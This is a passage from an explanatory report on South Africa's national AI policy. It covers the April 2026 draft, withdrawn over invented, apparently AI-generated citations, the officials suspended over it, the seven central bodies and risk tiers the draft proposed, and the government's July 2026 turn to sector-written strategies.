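# South Africa's shift to a sector-led national AI policy

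## South Africa's AI policy before July 2026

In July 2026 South Africa's government changed its approach to national artificial intelligence (AI) policy. It now planned to issue national guidelines and leave individual sectors, such as health, finance and education, to write their own AI strategies. Three months earlier, the communications minister had withdrawn the first draft of the policy, whose reference list contained sources that did not exist. As of 6 December 2026, no national AI policy is in force. Whitehead (2026) still treated the policy as unfinished on 1 December in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that the minister promised in September to put a new draft before Cabinet by the end of March 2027.

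The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT), under Minister Solly Malatsi, is responsible for South Africa's national AI policy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia among the few African countries that have already adopted one.

### How a national policy is made

A national policy sets out the government's aims and principles in a particular field. Under section 85(2)(b) of the Constitution, the president and Cabinet develop and implement national policy. Malatsi relied on that section when he published the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) (the April draft).

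*Timeline for SA's national AI policy revealed* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports the steps that Mlindi Mashologu, a deputy director-general in the DCDT, described to Parliament's communications committee on 24 February 2026. The department writes a draft and takes it to the government's clusters, which are groups of departments with related work, and then to Cabinet. If Cabinet approves, the minister publishes the draft in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, and the public has a fixed period to comment, in this case 60 days. The department then revises the draft in response to the comments, and Cabinet adopts the final version.

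Cabinet therefore decides twice, and its first approval only allows the government to seek public comment. The April draft got only that first approval. Mashologu expected sector strategies, ethical guidelines and regulations to follow adoption, with the whole set complete in the 2027/28 financial year, which runs from April 2027 to March 2028. He told the committee that each sector would use the policy to write a strategy suited to its own conditions, rather than follow a blanket framework.

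When Cabinet adopts a policy, it commits the government to a direction, but companies and citizens still have no legal duty to follow it. Guidelines are more practical because they explain how to apply the principles to actual decisions, and a department or regulator can issue them without going to Parliament. They are also only advice unless an Act, a regulation or a licence condition makes compliance compulsory.

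An Act is a law that Parliament has passed and the president has signed. A minister or regulator can make binding regulations under a power granted by an Act, and a court can set aside a regulation that exceeds that power. South Africa has no Act specifically on AI, but its data protection law, the Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA), applies to AI systems that process personal information.

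The DCDT was not always careful with these distinctions. One sentence of the April draft reads "The guidelines espoused in this policy must be followed", as though the text were already law. Elsewhere the department described the policy, more accurately, as a basis for regulations and perhaps for later legislation. Even if Cabinet had adopted the draft unchanged, any new duty on a company would still have required a regulation or an Act.

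### From the presidential commission to the April draft

The policy grew out of the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an advisory body on digital technology and the economy, which reported in 2020. Mashologu said work on an AI framework began that year. He also told Parliament, according to Mzekandaba, that South Africa had led development of an AI blueprint for the African Union in 2021.

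The DCDT released a discussion document in April 2024 and a National AI Policy Framework in August 2024. In preparing the framework, officials compared the strategies of the Netherlands, Chile, Thailand, Norway and Rwanda, and looked at the European Union's AI Act. The department received 32 submissions on the framework. The reference list of the April draft names most of the submitters, including the banking and insurance associations, Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom, the City of Cape Town and the Information Regulator, the independent body that enforces POPIA.

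A full draft was not ready for Cabinet for another year and a half. In February 2026, some members of Parliament asked whether the department could finish before 2027/28, and its most senior official, Director-General Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, agreed that it should review its time frames. Malatsi had earlier denied any deliberate delay. Cabinet approved the draft for comment on 25 March 2026, a decision that the Gazette notice combines with a special sitting on 1 April. Malatsi published the 86-page draft on 10 April, with comments due by 10 June. It proposed several new AI institutions alongside the sector strategies.

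In an explanatory note, the DCDT described the draft as "a work-in-progress" and a starting point. It said it had deliberately left some wording open so that industry and specialists could help settle the definitions. Under the note's schedule, the department would finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended on 31 March, ten days before the public could read the draft.

### The invented references

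The draft lasted 16 days. On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi about problems with it, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*, and the next day the news site News24 published its own findings.

For News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), reporters went through the 67 entries in the reference list, searched for the articles and wrote to journal editors. They printed five entries that they could not match to any real publication. One was an article in the "AI Policy Journal", a journal of which they found no trace. The other four named real journals:

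- The managing editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, Dominic Griffiths, said that the journal had never published the article on legal frameworks for AI, nor anyone with the surname of its supposed first author.
- Karamjit Gill, editor-in-chief of *AI & Society*, could not locate an article on AI ethics in emerging economies.
- Louise Simpson, managing editor of the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, confirmed that an article on AI and social justice did not exist.
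- The reporters looked in the issue of the *Journal of African Law* that supposedly carried an article on digital rights and did not find it there.

Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of the citations himself and reached the same conclusion.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are known to invent references, an error usually called hallucination. Anné Verhoef, director of the AI Hub at North-West University, told News24 that these systems predict what text would look credible in a given place. Where a citation belongs, they can produce one with plausible authors, a real journal and a page range, whether or not the article exists.

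The number of invented sources is less certain than some later coverage implies. News24 reported "at least six" but named only five and said it could not establish the exact figure. Reports from May and June instead gave six as the maximum; Mzekandaba (2026), in *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*, wrote of "as many as six". DLA Piper says at least 10% of the references to academic sources were invented. Six out of 67 entries is 9%, but that understates the problem, because 28 of the entries are comments that companies, public bodies and individuals submitted on the 2024 framework. Only about 25 are scholarly books or papers, and six invented sources would be roughly a quarter of those.

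The five sources that News24 named appear only in the list at the end of the April draft. They support neither the policy proposals nor the background text, and none of the draft's 24 footnotes cites them. Twenty-two of the footnotes belong to the opening definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning. The other two cover a method for thinking about the future and a quotation from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

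That gives some support to the DCDT's first defence, that the errors did not affect the substance, but it also reflects poorly on the draft. The passages proposing new regulators and a compensation fund have no footnotes, so readers could not tell what evidence, if any, supported each proposal, and the long reference list made the research look deeper than it was. Nobody seems to have checked the footnotes against the list, either. The footnote on the futures method cites a 2008 article by Sohail Inayatullah, but the list includes only a 2023 article by him.

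### The withdrawal

When News24 first asked about the citations, the department spoke of "minor referencing discrepancies" and said it was reviewing the list. Khusela Diko, the African National Congress (ANC) MP who chairs Parliament's communications committee, called for the draft's withdrawal. Malatsi withdrew it on Sunday 26 April. Contradicting his own department, he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) from SAnews, the government news agency. He said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without proper verification. He promised "consequence management", the South African public service's phrase for disciplinary action, for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

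The formal withdrawal took until June. On 5 June, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, announced that Cabinet had approved it, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). She said the draft was published in March, but the Gazette is dated 10 April. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that a Gazette notice of 12 June withdrew the draft "in its entirety" with immediate effect. The original deadline for comments was 10 June.

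### The suspended officials and the missed checks

On 30 April Jordan-Dyani placed two officials, whom she did not name, on precautionary suspension while an investigation continued. In a statement quoted in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy* (Moyo, 2026), she blamed "the irresponsible use of AI tools". TechCentral (2026) reported that the Department of Home Affairs suspended two of its own officials in the same week, after AI-invented references were found in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugee protection. Cabinet had approved that document too, so the weakness was not limited to the DCDT.

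Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani answered questions in Parliament on 26 May. Jordan-Dyani said the two officials had since acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which they had not disclosed at the time. She traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background material. When Diko asked whether the invented sources had come from that document, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said this was still under investigation, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*.

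The Chilean explanation does not fit the entries well. Four of the five titles that News24 printed mention South Africa, and the fifth is about Africa. It would be odd for a Chilean policy document to cite several articles on South African AI law and ethics. A language model working on a South African text could easily produce such titles, but that would mean it had been used for more than light editing. The department had not publicly settled the question by the time of the hearing.

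Several committee members doubted that two officials could account for a failure of this size, because many people had handled the draft before publication. ITWeb reported their concern that the pair might become scapegoats, a word Jordan-Dyani rejected. Malatsi accepted that the department had a problem with its systems as well as its people, and he included his own office: "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference". He called it a "massive oversight" (Polity, 2026). In September, he told an audience at the GovTech conference that his side had given "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards. *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) takes its title from his admission that this feedback had not covered the bibliography.

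Malatsi told the committee that the department had been vulnerable because it lacked systems for detecting undisclosed AI use. This is true but incomplete, because News24's reporters needed no such system. They searched for titles and emailed editors, which any official could have done during the months when the draft was moving between clusters and Cabinet.

Jordan-Dyani said in May that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks and that she intended to finish the process within 60 days. She stressed that a precautionary suspension is not a finding of guilt. ITWeb reported that the investigation was still open on 15 June.

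The DCDT has also written internal rules on AI. They do not forbid its use, and both Malatsi and Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that using AI was not in itself misconduct. Officials must disclose when they use an AI tool in official work and verify its output, and it must be clear who is responsible for the result. Jordan-Dyani wanted to add technical checks so that the department would no longer rely on officials to disclose their use. In May, Moonstone described the framework as under development, but Mzekandaba reported from the same hearing that the department was already enforcing it. The DCDT is working with the National School of Government, which trains public servants, on guidance that other state institutions could use. The rules and guidance cover officials' own work and place no duty on anyone outside government.

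The withdrawal did not affect the policy framework of August 2024. *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, a client bulletin from the law firm Fasken, described that framework as still in place and useful to organisations drafting their own AI rules, and noted that POPIA applied to AI tools in the meantime. The law firm also expected the framework to shape the next draft, so the policy's direction would probably not change much once the department had dealt with its citations. By the end of May, Malatsi had appointed seven outside experts to advise on the new text.

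## What the withdrawn April 2026 draft proposed

The April draft proposed seven new national AI bodies. It also proposed that each sector manage AI through its own strategy and existing regulators. The DCDT did not settle how the two plans would fit together. Commentators had described a policy without a central AI regulator before the draft was published, but some later saw mainly a set of new central bodies. None of the proposals relied on the invented references. Until the department releases a new version, the April text remains the most detailed public statement of what it intended.

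### Aims and interventions

The department's stated vision was "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". It named education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors, with public administration as a tool for bringing AI into them. Nearly half of the document is a chapter of detailed proposals, or interventions, under six pillars:

- Capacity and talent development covers AI teaching from primary school to university, retraining for workers whose jobs are at risk, national data centres, supercomputers and wider internet access.
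- AI for inclusive growth and job creation covers research centres, tax breaks, an AI Innovation Fund and start-up programmes on Singapore's model.
- Responsible governance covers cybersecurity, data protection and a code of conduct for AI professionals.
- Ethical and inclusive AI covers ethical guidelines, tests for bias and four of the seven new bodies.
- Cultural preservation and international integration covers translation between South Africa's 12 official languages, digital archives of indigenous music and literature, and alignment with African and global standards.
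- Human-centred deployment covers human control over critical decisions, explanations for the people affected, and AI in public services.

Most interventions in the draft were a few sentences long, with no deadline or responsible institution, and some conflicted. The draft recommended using international cloud providers and offshore computing capacity, partly to spare the local electricity supply. It then added "a contrary view" that foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk, and called for local investment as well. It also proposed that information that is neither private nor regulated should be a public good, and in the next sentence proposed the same for "local personal data", which POPIA protects.

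In *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a director at the law firm Werksmans, found a related conflict in the draft. The department endorsed data minimisation, which means collecting no more personal information than a task needs. It also wanted a national effort to assemble large datasets for AI, but did not explain how to do both.

Other critics thought the draft offered the AI industry too little. According to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), it was likely to disappoint developers because it treated AI mainly as a technology to govern and gave little guidance on support for local models and computing capacity. The technology investor Stafford Masie warned in an open letter that South Africa risked "regulating away" its part in the global AI economy, according to iAfrica (2026). The draft lists many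 incentives, including grants, subsidies and legal exemptions that would let government buy directly from start-ups. But the department attached no amounts to them, so a start-up could not tell what support to expect.

### The seven new bodies

Section 4.6 of the draft lists seven entities that the policy would create:

- The National AI Commission, also called the National AI Office, would coordinate the policy, bring government, industry and civil society together, and monitor progress.
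- The AI Ethics Board would enforce ethical governance on bias, privacy and fairness. It would take advice from companies' own ethics boards when it reviewed guidelines.
- The AI Regulatory Authority would monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certificates and assess how systems affect human rights and gender equality.
- The AI Ombudsperson Office would let people challenge AI-driven decisions and obtain redress.
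- The AI Insurance Superfund would compensate people or organisations for harm from AI where liability was hard to determine.
- The National AI Safety Institute would work with similar bodies abroad on the science of AI safety, and would write and update safety guidelines.
- The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre would monitor the delivery of services across government and society in order to make it more efficient.

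The department discussed the legal form of only two of the seven proposed institutions. The Ethics Board could be a non-profit company, and its relationship with the DCDT would determine whether it became a Schedule 3 public entity (a state body under the Public Finance Management Act) or a more independent company with some public money. The entry for the Commission contains the same sentence, still with the word "Board", so the drafters probably copied it without adapting it. They also suggested that the Commission could house some of the other institutions, which would mean fewer than seven separate organisations.

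Legal form matters most for the Regulatory Authority, because a body needs powers from an Act to audit private companies without their consent. The department did not say whether it would ask Parliament to pass one. The Ethics Board was meant to "enforce" ethical governance, but a non-profit company has no authority over other companies unless they accept it or an Act provides it. The draft also did not say whether the Ombudsperson's findings would be binding.

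The names are inconsistent too. The list of objectives includes only the Commission, the Ethics Board and the Regulatory Authority. The section directly below the list of seven introduces an "AI Regulatory Council", a name that appears nowhere else, and does not mention the Authority. The two may be the same body. In a later passage on bias, the department proposed an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes systems, although the Regulatory Authority was already responsible for issuing certificates.

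The draft gave several tasks to more than one body. The DCDT would "oversee AI regulatory compliance", while the Regulatory Authority would monitor compliance. Under the governance chapter, the Authority and the Ethics Board would jointly handle monitoring and audits. The South African Human Rights Commission, an existing constitutional body, would also check AI systems for bias and for compliance with human rights law.

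The draft lists the Monitoring Centre among entities "for regulation of AI", but the centre would use AI to watch services, and nothing in its description concerns regulating AI systems. The chapter on monitoring proposes a possibly related "AI cross-system intelligence integration mechanism", which would combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". The department did not explain whose activity it meant, who would run the system or how POPIA would limit it.

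#### The Insurance Superfund

Of the seven, the Superfund attracted the most curiosity. The Citizen's *SA Draft AI Policy unveils superfund and sweeping oversight framework* (2026) called it the centrepiece of the policy, but the main proposal is only two sentences long, and a later chapter repeats it almost word for word. The department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, a state fund that compensates people injured in road accidents. It justified the proposal by saying that some AI systems operate in "ambiguous decision-making spaces", where it is difficult to establish who is liable.

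The proposal responds to a real problem. As the law firm Michalsons (2026) explained, harm from AI can involve a developer, a company that deploys the system, a supplier of data and a user, and it can rarely be traced to just one of them. A person with a valid complaint could spend years finding out whom to sue, and a fund could pay them before that is settled.

The department left out almost everything else that a fund needs. DLA Piper asked who would count as an affected person, how claimants would prove harm, how the fund would calculate compensation and who would pay for it. A fuel levy finances the Road Accident Fund and is easy to collect because motorists pay it at the pump, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Michalsons suggested a levy on high-risk systems, compulsory contributions from organisations in sensitive sectors, or money from the state budget, each of which would put the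 cost on a different group.

The draft also requires every organisation to name an official or entity accountable for its AI systems. That would help claimants find someone to complain to, but an accountable official is not necessarily liable in law, so claimants could still need the Superfund. Michalsons warned companies that the fund would not remove their liability. The law firm Deneys (2026) advised financial companies that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection to follow the proposal closely, since it could change how the law divides liability.

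### What the draft left to sectors

The department wrote in the explanatory note that a general national policy "cannot, and should not, address every aspect of AI", and that its main purpose would be to set the principles that guide each sector. Malatsi made the same point when he published the draft, according to The Citizen. The April plan therefore already included sector strategies, which the government put at the centre of its approach in July.

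Working groups would write a roadmap for each sector, and strategies and guidelines would follow from those roadmaps. The note lists manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade as examples and allows for other sectors where a need arises. None of the five is among the draft's critical sectors. A later chapter lists healthcare, agriculture, education, finance and manufacturing as examples for sector roadmaps, so only manufacturing is in both lists.

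Each strategy would have a timetable, milestones, measurable targets, a responsible institution and "a linked budget". Measures of progress could include how widely the sector had adopted AI, how well it met ethical benchmarks and how far it had reduced bias. The department did not say who would convene the working groups, who would approve a finished strategy or what would happen if a sector never produced one.

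Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields. The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), which regulates telecommunications, broadcasting and postal services, would deal with AI in networks and broadcasting. The Information Regulator would deal with data privacy, the Competition Commission with fairness in digital markets, and the financial regulators with AI in financial technology. The section that sets out these roles describes ICASA's in the most detail and gives the other regulators little more than a clause each. ICASA would help develop technical standards, require its licensees to assess the effects of high-risk algorithms, and run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision.

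A National AI Regulatory Forum, which the DCDT would coordinate, would bring together:

- ICASA, the Information Regulator and the Competition Commission
- the South African Reserve Bank, which is the central bank
- the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial companies treat their customers
- the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research organisation
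- the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition

The Forum would coordinate oversight, standards and ethical guidance. Its membership did not match the department's priorities, because it included no regulator or department from education, healthcare or agriculture. The gazetted list also left out all seven of the new bodies, although Michalsons and Deneys both read the draft as bringing them into the Forum.

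If sectors disagreed, the DCDT would "intervene to find solutions". The draft sets out no procedure for this and does not specify whether the department could impose a solution or only suggest one. This would matter in a dispute with a regulator that has statutory powers, because a policy alone could not authorise the DCDT to overrule the regulator.

### The three-year schedule

The explanatory note sets out three stages, each one a financial year.

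| Financial year | What the department planned to do |
|---|---|
| Year 1 (2025/26) | Finalise the policy; publish draft rules on unacceptable risks; start work on national guidelines |
| Year 2 (2026/27) | Publish the guidelines; put rules for high-risk uses into effect; publish draft rules for medium- and low-risk uses; adopt sector strategies; start designing the new institutions and secure funding |
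| Year 3 (2027/28) | Carry out everything that remained, with updates for changes in the technology |

Year 1, the 2025/26 financial year, had already ended when the draft appeared, although TechCentral described it as the current financial year on 10 April. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) correctly placed the process at the start of Year 2, with the final policy expected by the end of that year. On that schedule, the department would have had to finish two years' work in one.

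The printed schedule also differed from what officials had told Parliament in February. They had said sector strategies and supporting regulations would follow the policy's adoption, from 2027/28. Their presentation put the guidelines in that year as well, according to *SA's AI policy moves to comment phase* (Mawson, 2026). In the Gazette, both the guidelines and the strategies were due a year earlier. The department did not explain the difference, which probably arose because nobody updated the note before publication.

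Even if every step had happened on schedule, their order would have caused difficulties. Sectors would have had to adopt their strategies in the same year that the DCDT published the guidelines those strategies were supposed to follow. Rules for high-risk AI would have taken effect while the department was only starting to design the Regulatory Authority, so existing regulators would have had to enforce them at first. After adoption, the government would have reviewed the policy every three years, or sooner if the technology or the law changed significantly.

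### Unacceptable, high, medium and low risk

The schedule uses four levels of risk, and the department acknowledged the European Union's AI Act as an influence. The levels are meant to set stricter rules for systems that can do more harm and leave the rest fairly free. The draft does not define any of the four levels. It mentions unacceptable risk only in the schedule, without an example or a statement that the government would ban such systems.

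The draft gives examples only for the high-risk level, including credit scoring, law enforcement, healthcare and the control of water systems, energy grids and emergency responses. Operators of these systems would face most of the proposed duties. They would have to explain their systems' outputs, allow audits, tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them, and keep humans in control of critical decisions. An independent body would periodically certify high-stakes systems. The draft includes a licence for high-risk AI only as an option.

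Werksmans objected that the department had used the EU's terms but left the substance for later. Without definitions, a company could not tell which duties it would have. Michalsons expected sector authorities to decide with industry which uses counted as high-risk. That division of work is reasonable, since a health regulator knows more about diagnostic software than a communications department does. But it meant that this question, the main one about the risk system, would stay open until the sector strategies existed.

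The draft departed from its risk-based approach in one place by calling for mandatory gender and human rights assessments "for all AI systems, particularly in high-risk domains". Read literally, this would include low-risk systems such as spam filters.

The department also left the general style of regulation open. It described four approaches: putting ethics first, regulating flexibly, concentrating on economic growth and following global standards. It recommended a combination that varied by sector. A later chapter adds principles-based regulation, "guardrails" and a "Just AI" approach aimed at inequality. Each of these three is marked as an option, yet each begins "The policy advocates for". New legislation for particular sectors is another option.

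Daily Maverick (2026) saw a loophole in this open wording. It cited a passage on "black box" systems, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. There, the department recommended choosing carefully which uses need oversight instead of rejecting every opaque system. The newspaper argued that developers could escape transparency rules by claiming that their models were too advanced to regulate. Other parts of the draft weaken that objection because they require high-risk and public-sector systems to be auditable. But the draft did not define "high-risk", so a developer could still argue that its system was not high-risk.

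### Opposite readings before and after publication

Before the draft was public, the first commentators relied on the DCDT's 24 February briefing to Parliament and described a policy with no central AI regulator. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) called the decision against a single regulator perhaps the briefing's most significant structural point, and compared the approach with those of the United Kingdom and India. Mawson repeated this reading on 5 April. The day before the Gazette appeared, TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) discussed the approach under the heading "No super-regulator" and contrasted South Africa with Nigeria and Kenya, which it described as moving towards central control.

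Coverage of the draft changed sharply on 10 April, when TechCentral called it "a bureaucrat's dream" and led with its seven new oversight bodies. Werksmans said that adding these bodies to the existing regulators was "a recipe for overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability".

Timing explains part of the contrast. TechCabal appears to have used a different text. It gave the draft's date as October 2024 and described an AI Advisory Council and a National AI Coordination Office, neither of which is in the gazetted version. The plan may also have changed after the February briefing, where officials presented five pillars instead of six.

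But the gazetted text supports both readings. One intervention listed the Commission, the Ethics Board, the Regulatory Authority and the Ombudsperson. The next instructed government to use "the current institutional frameworks effectively" and named the Information Regulator, ICASA and the Competition Commission among the bodies to rely on. The department argued that AI needs both horizontal rules, which apply across all sectors, and vertical rules, which apply within one. Many governments combine the two, but the draft does not show where one kind would stop and the other begin.

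If a bank used AI to decide on loans, the financial regulators would supervise its use of AI, and the Information Regulator would supervise its use of personal information. The Regulatory Authority could also audit the system and refuse to certify it, and a customer who was denied a loan could go to the Ombudsperson. The draft did not specify whose decision would prevail if the financial regulators accepted the system and the Authority did not.

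The draft proposed several AI regulators, so officials could still have said truthfully that there would be no single one. But it gave one authority a general mandate to audit and certify AI, which comes close to what officials seemed to rule out in February.

Law firms that read the gazetted version closely tended to describe both halves. Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy* (2026) predicted similar but not uniform rules across sectors and called a general AI Act unlikely in the near future. It advised companies to set up one governance system under a senior official to avoid a separate compliance process for each regulator. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2026) listed new and existing institutions side by side and reminded businesses that the draft created no binding obligations.

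The firms disagreed on the number of new bodies. Deneys listed all seven. Webber Wentzel listed six, omitting the Monitoring Centre. Michalsons counted five because it also omitted the Monitoring Centre and discussed the Superfund separately.

### Cost and funding

The department gave no budget for any of the seven bodies, as TechCentral noted on the day of publication. The only sum of money in the draft is an unsourced estimate that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the global economy by 2030. A section on resources lists spending on data centres, supercomputers, start-ups and research grants, along with tax breaks and subsidies, but gives no amounts. The department's entire budget for 2026/27 was R2.55 billion, according to iAfrica.

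The draft gave some indication of where money might come from. The Commission and the Ethics Board might receive partial public funding, government and industry would jointly fund some research centres, and each sector would set a budget for its own targets. DLA Piper considered public-private partnerships a workable way to pay for infrastructure if government could speed up its procurement. It assumed that taxpayers would finance the Superfund and questioned this because public finances were already strained. Werksmans feared that the country would end up with "impressive-sounding institutions" that lacked the money, staff and political independence to do their work.

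Before the draft went to Cabinet, it passed the Socio-Economic Impact Assessment System, the government's procedure for examining the likely effects of a proposal. Baker McKenzie took the certification as a sign of broad support among departments. If the assessment produced cost estimates, the published text did not include them. The department was scheduled to start designing the institutions and looking for funding only in Year 2, after Cabinet had adopted the policy that created them.

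## What changed in July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the news site TechCentral reported that the government had changed direction on AI and would "provide guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own artificial intelligence strategies" (van Rooyen, 2026, *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*). The DCDT was then rewriting the withdrawn April draft with advice from seven outside experts. That draft had already included both national guidelines and sector strategies, so how much changed in July depends mainly on what happens to the central bodies the draft proposed, which the government has not publicly settled.

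### How firm the plan was

In van Rooyen's summary, "government" could mean Cabinet, Malatsi or an official in his department. A Cabinet decision would commit every department to the plan, including Health and Basic Education. Malatsi could instruct only his own department, and an official describing work in progress would not commit any department to the plan.

Cabinet is unlikely to have made a final decision in July, because it approves a policy as a text and the new text was not ready. Mzekandaba reported that in May the DCDT planned to take the text to Cabinet in November. By late October the target was March 2027, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*. Cabinet could have agreed on a general direction in July, but it could still have changed its mind when it saw the draft.

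The technology company Prosus, which follows the policy closely, also thought most of the work lay ahead. In its *South Africa can do more than take a seat*, dated 3 August 2026, David Tudor, general counsel of Prosus and the technology company Naspers, praised the country for consulting an expert panel "before drafting". However, Malatsi had appointed the panel only after withdrawing a complete draft.

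The July report is therefore best read as a plan for the redraft, but nobody outside government has been able to check whether the redraft follows it. Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the DCDT will not publish the redraft until Cabinet approves it for comment. In November, officials told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on it, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

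### Diko's speech on the same day

Khusela Diko, who chairs that committee, also spoke about AI governance on 29 July. The Parliament of South Africa (2026) had announced her speech the day before as the keynote address at a Naspers and Prosus symposium at the Johannesburg stock exchange. Diko was giving the view of her committee, which scrutinises the DCDT but does not make its policy. Her speech is easy to confuse with the government's plan because the date and some of the ideas are the same.

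She was explicit about institutions. Her committee considered the existing ones "sufficient" and wanted them to coordinate better, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*, who contrasted this with the many oversight bodies in the April draft. Diko named three regulators that already deal with AI products: ICASA, the Competition Commission and the National Consumer Commission. She also wanted a forum of technology and media regulators to coordinate the work of four bodies:

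- ICASA
- the Information Regulator
- the Film and Publication Board, which classifies films, games and some online content
- the .za Domain Name Authority, which manages South African internet addresses

This forum would be a weak centre for a sector-led policy. It has no member from health, finance or education, and it includes only one of Diko's three regulators, ICASA. The forum proposed in the April draft at least included the financial regulators.

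Diko also described a gap in current laws. She said they cover the data that goes into an AI system and what comes out, but mostly do not cover how the system gets from one to the other. If she is right, coordination between regulators would not close the gap, because they would have no rule to enforce on that point. Parliament, or a regulator with the necessary powers under an existing Act, would have to make one.

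### The July plan and the April draft compared

The table compares the April draft with the plan as van Rooyen summarised it.

| | April draft | July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes sector strategies | Working groups prepare roadmaps, and strategies follow | Each sector writes its own |
| What the centre issues | A national policy, guidelines, and rules for different levels of risk | Guidelines |
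| The seven new bodies | The policy would create them | Left open |
| Who enforces | Existing regulators and some of the new bodies | Left open |
| When sector strategies are due | 2026/27 | Left open |

#### Who writes the strategies

Before July, members of the government gave different accounts of who would write the strategies. In February Mashologu told MPs that each sector would write its own. In April Deputy President Paul Mashatile said that the national policy itself would establish strategies for manufacturing, energy and other sectors, SAnews reported. The explanatory note to the April draft fell somewhere between the two. The working groups would follow "each Cluster's sectors", which ties them to how government groups its departments, but the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies did not say who would sit on them.

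The July plan matches Mashologu's version. It could make a practical difference if it lets professional bodies and regulators draft a strategy themselves instead of commenting on one that officials have written, but it would make very little difference if "sector" turns out to mean the national department responsible for the field.

#### What the centre issues

The DCDT has continued to prepare a national policy for Cabinet, so the guidelines do not seem to replace it. The redraft might set out principles and leave the guidelines for later, as the April schedule did, or it might include the guidelines.

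The April draft also promised national rules on unacceptable and high-risk uses of AI. If central government issued only guidelines, a ban on a particular use would have to come from Parliament or from individual regulators in their own fields.

Much of the April draft dealt with matters other than regulation, and Bowmans identified roles in it for state funders such as the Industrial Development Corporation and the Technology Innovation Agency. A health or transport strategy could include a request for computing capacity, but tax breaks and a national data centre would still require a national plan, however much the government left to sectors.

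#### The new bodies and enforcement

The seven bodies existed only as proposals in a draft that Malatsi had already withdrawn by July, so the government did not drop them that month. The redraft can include, merge or omit them without a separate decision to abolish them.

Some of these bodies would fit a sector-led policy quite easily. The National AI Safety Institute was supposed to write and update safety guidelines, which is the kind of work the July plan gives to the centre. The National AI Commission could help sectors with their strategies and track progress. The AI Regulatory Authority is much harder to fit, because it would audit and certify systems in fields that already have a regulator.

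Brand, an analyst interviewed for Currency's *SA’s AI policy needs a reboot — not a funeral, say analysts*, argued in April that some of the bodies' functions could also be combined. He thought the draft had not examined the Information Regulator's role closely enough, given how much AI governance overlaps with data protection.

For now, enforcement stays with the existing regulators, whose powers come from Acts of Parliament.

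### Earlier signs of a sector-based approach

The DCDT was already describing a sector-based policy ten months before the July report. In September 2025, Dumisani Sondlo, the department's AI policy lead, told the GovTech conference, "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy." Schutters (2025) reports in *SA's AI policy refuses to take the human out of the machine* that each sector would get a menu of governance options, including risk-based frameworks and guardrails. Government bodies would coordinate between sectors rather than impose rules from above. Sondlo called the policy "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough".

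A menu may give sectors more freedom than guidelines, which normally recommend a course of action. With a menu, two sectors can choose different approaches to the same risk. Schutters asked at the time how the department would keep such a flexible framework from becoming "a regulatory vacuum".

Officials still described the policy in similar terms in early 2026. ITWeb quoted Cabinet's reason for treating sectors differently: "AI deployment and risk profiles differ across sectors".

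These descriptions differed on how binding the sector rules would be. Alfred Mmoto, a deputy director-general in the DCDT, told MPs in February that the policy would be overarching and that sector-specific regulations would have to follow, according to TechCentral. He called the approach "the middle of the road" and said the department shared concerns about the European Union's rules. His account is compatible with Sondlo's, because a regulator can make regulations under an existing Act without new legislation. But strategies are not binding as regulations are, so the approach has become softer since February if the strategies in the July plan are meant to replace the regulations Mmoto described. It has hardly changed if those regulations are still to come.

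Sondlo's speech is a reason for caution about the July plan, because his summary of the unpublished draft turned out to be a poor guide to its contents. Schutters reported that when he spoke, the draft had already been through the government's clusters and was waiting to go to Cabinet. Daily Maverick counted six pillars in it, the same number as in the gazetted version, so he was probably describing an earlier form of much the same document. Yet the text that the public read in April contained seven new central bodies and several options for new legislation.

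### A break or a change of emphasis

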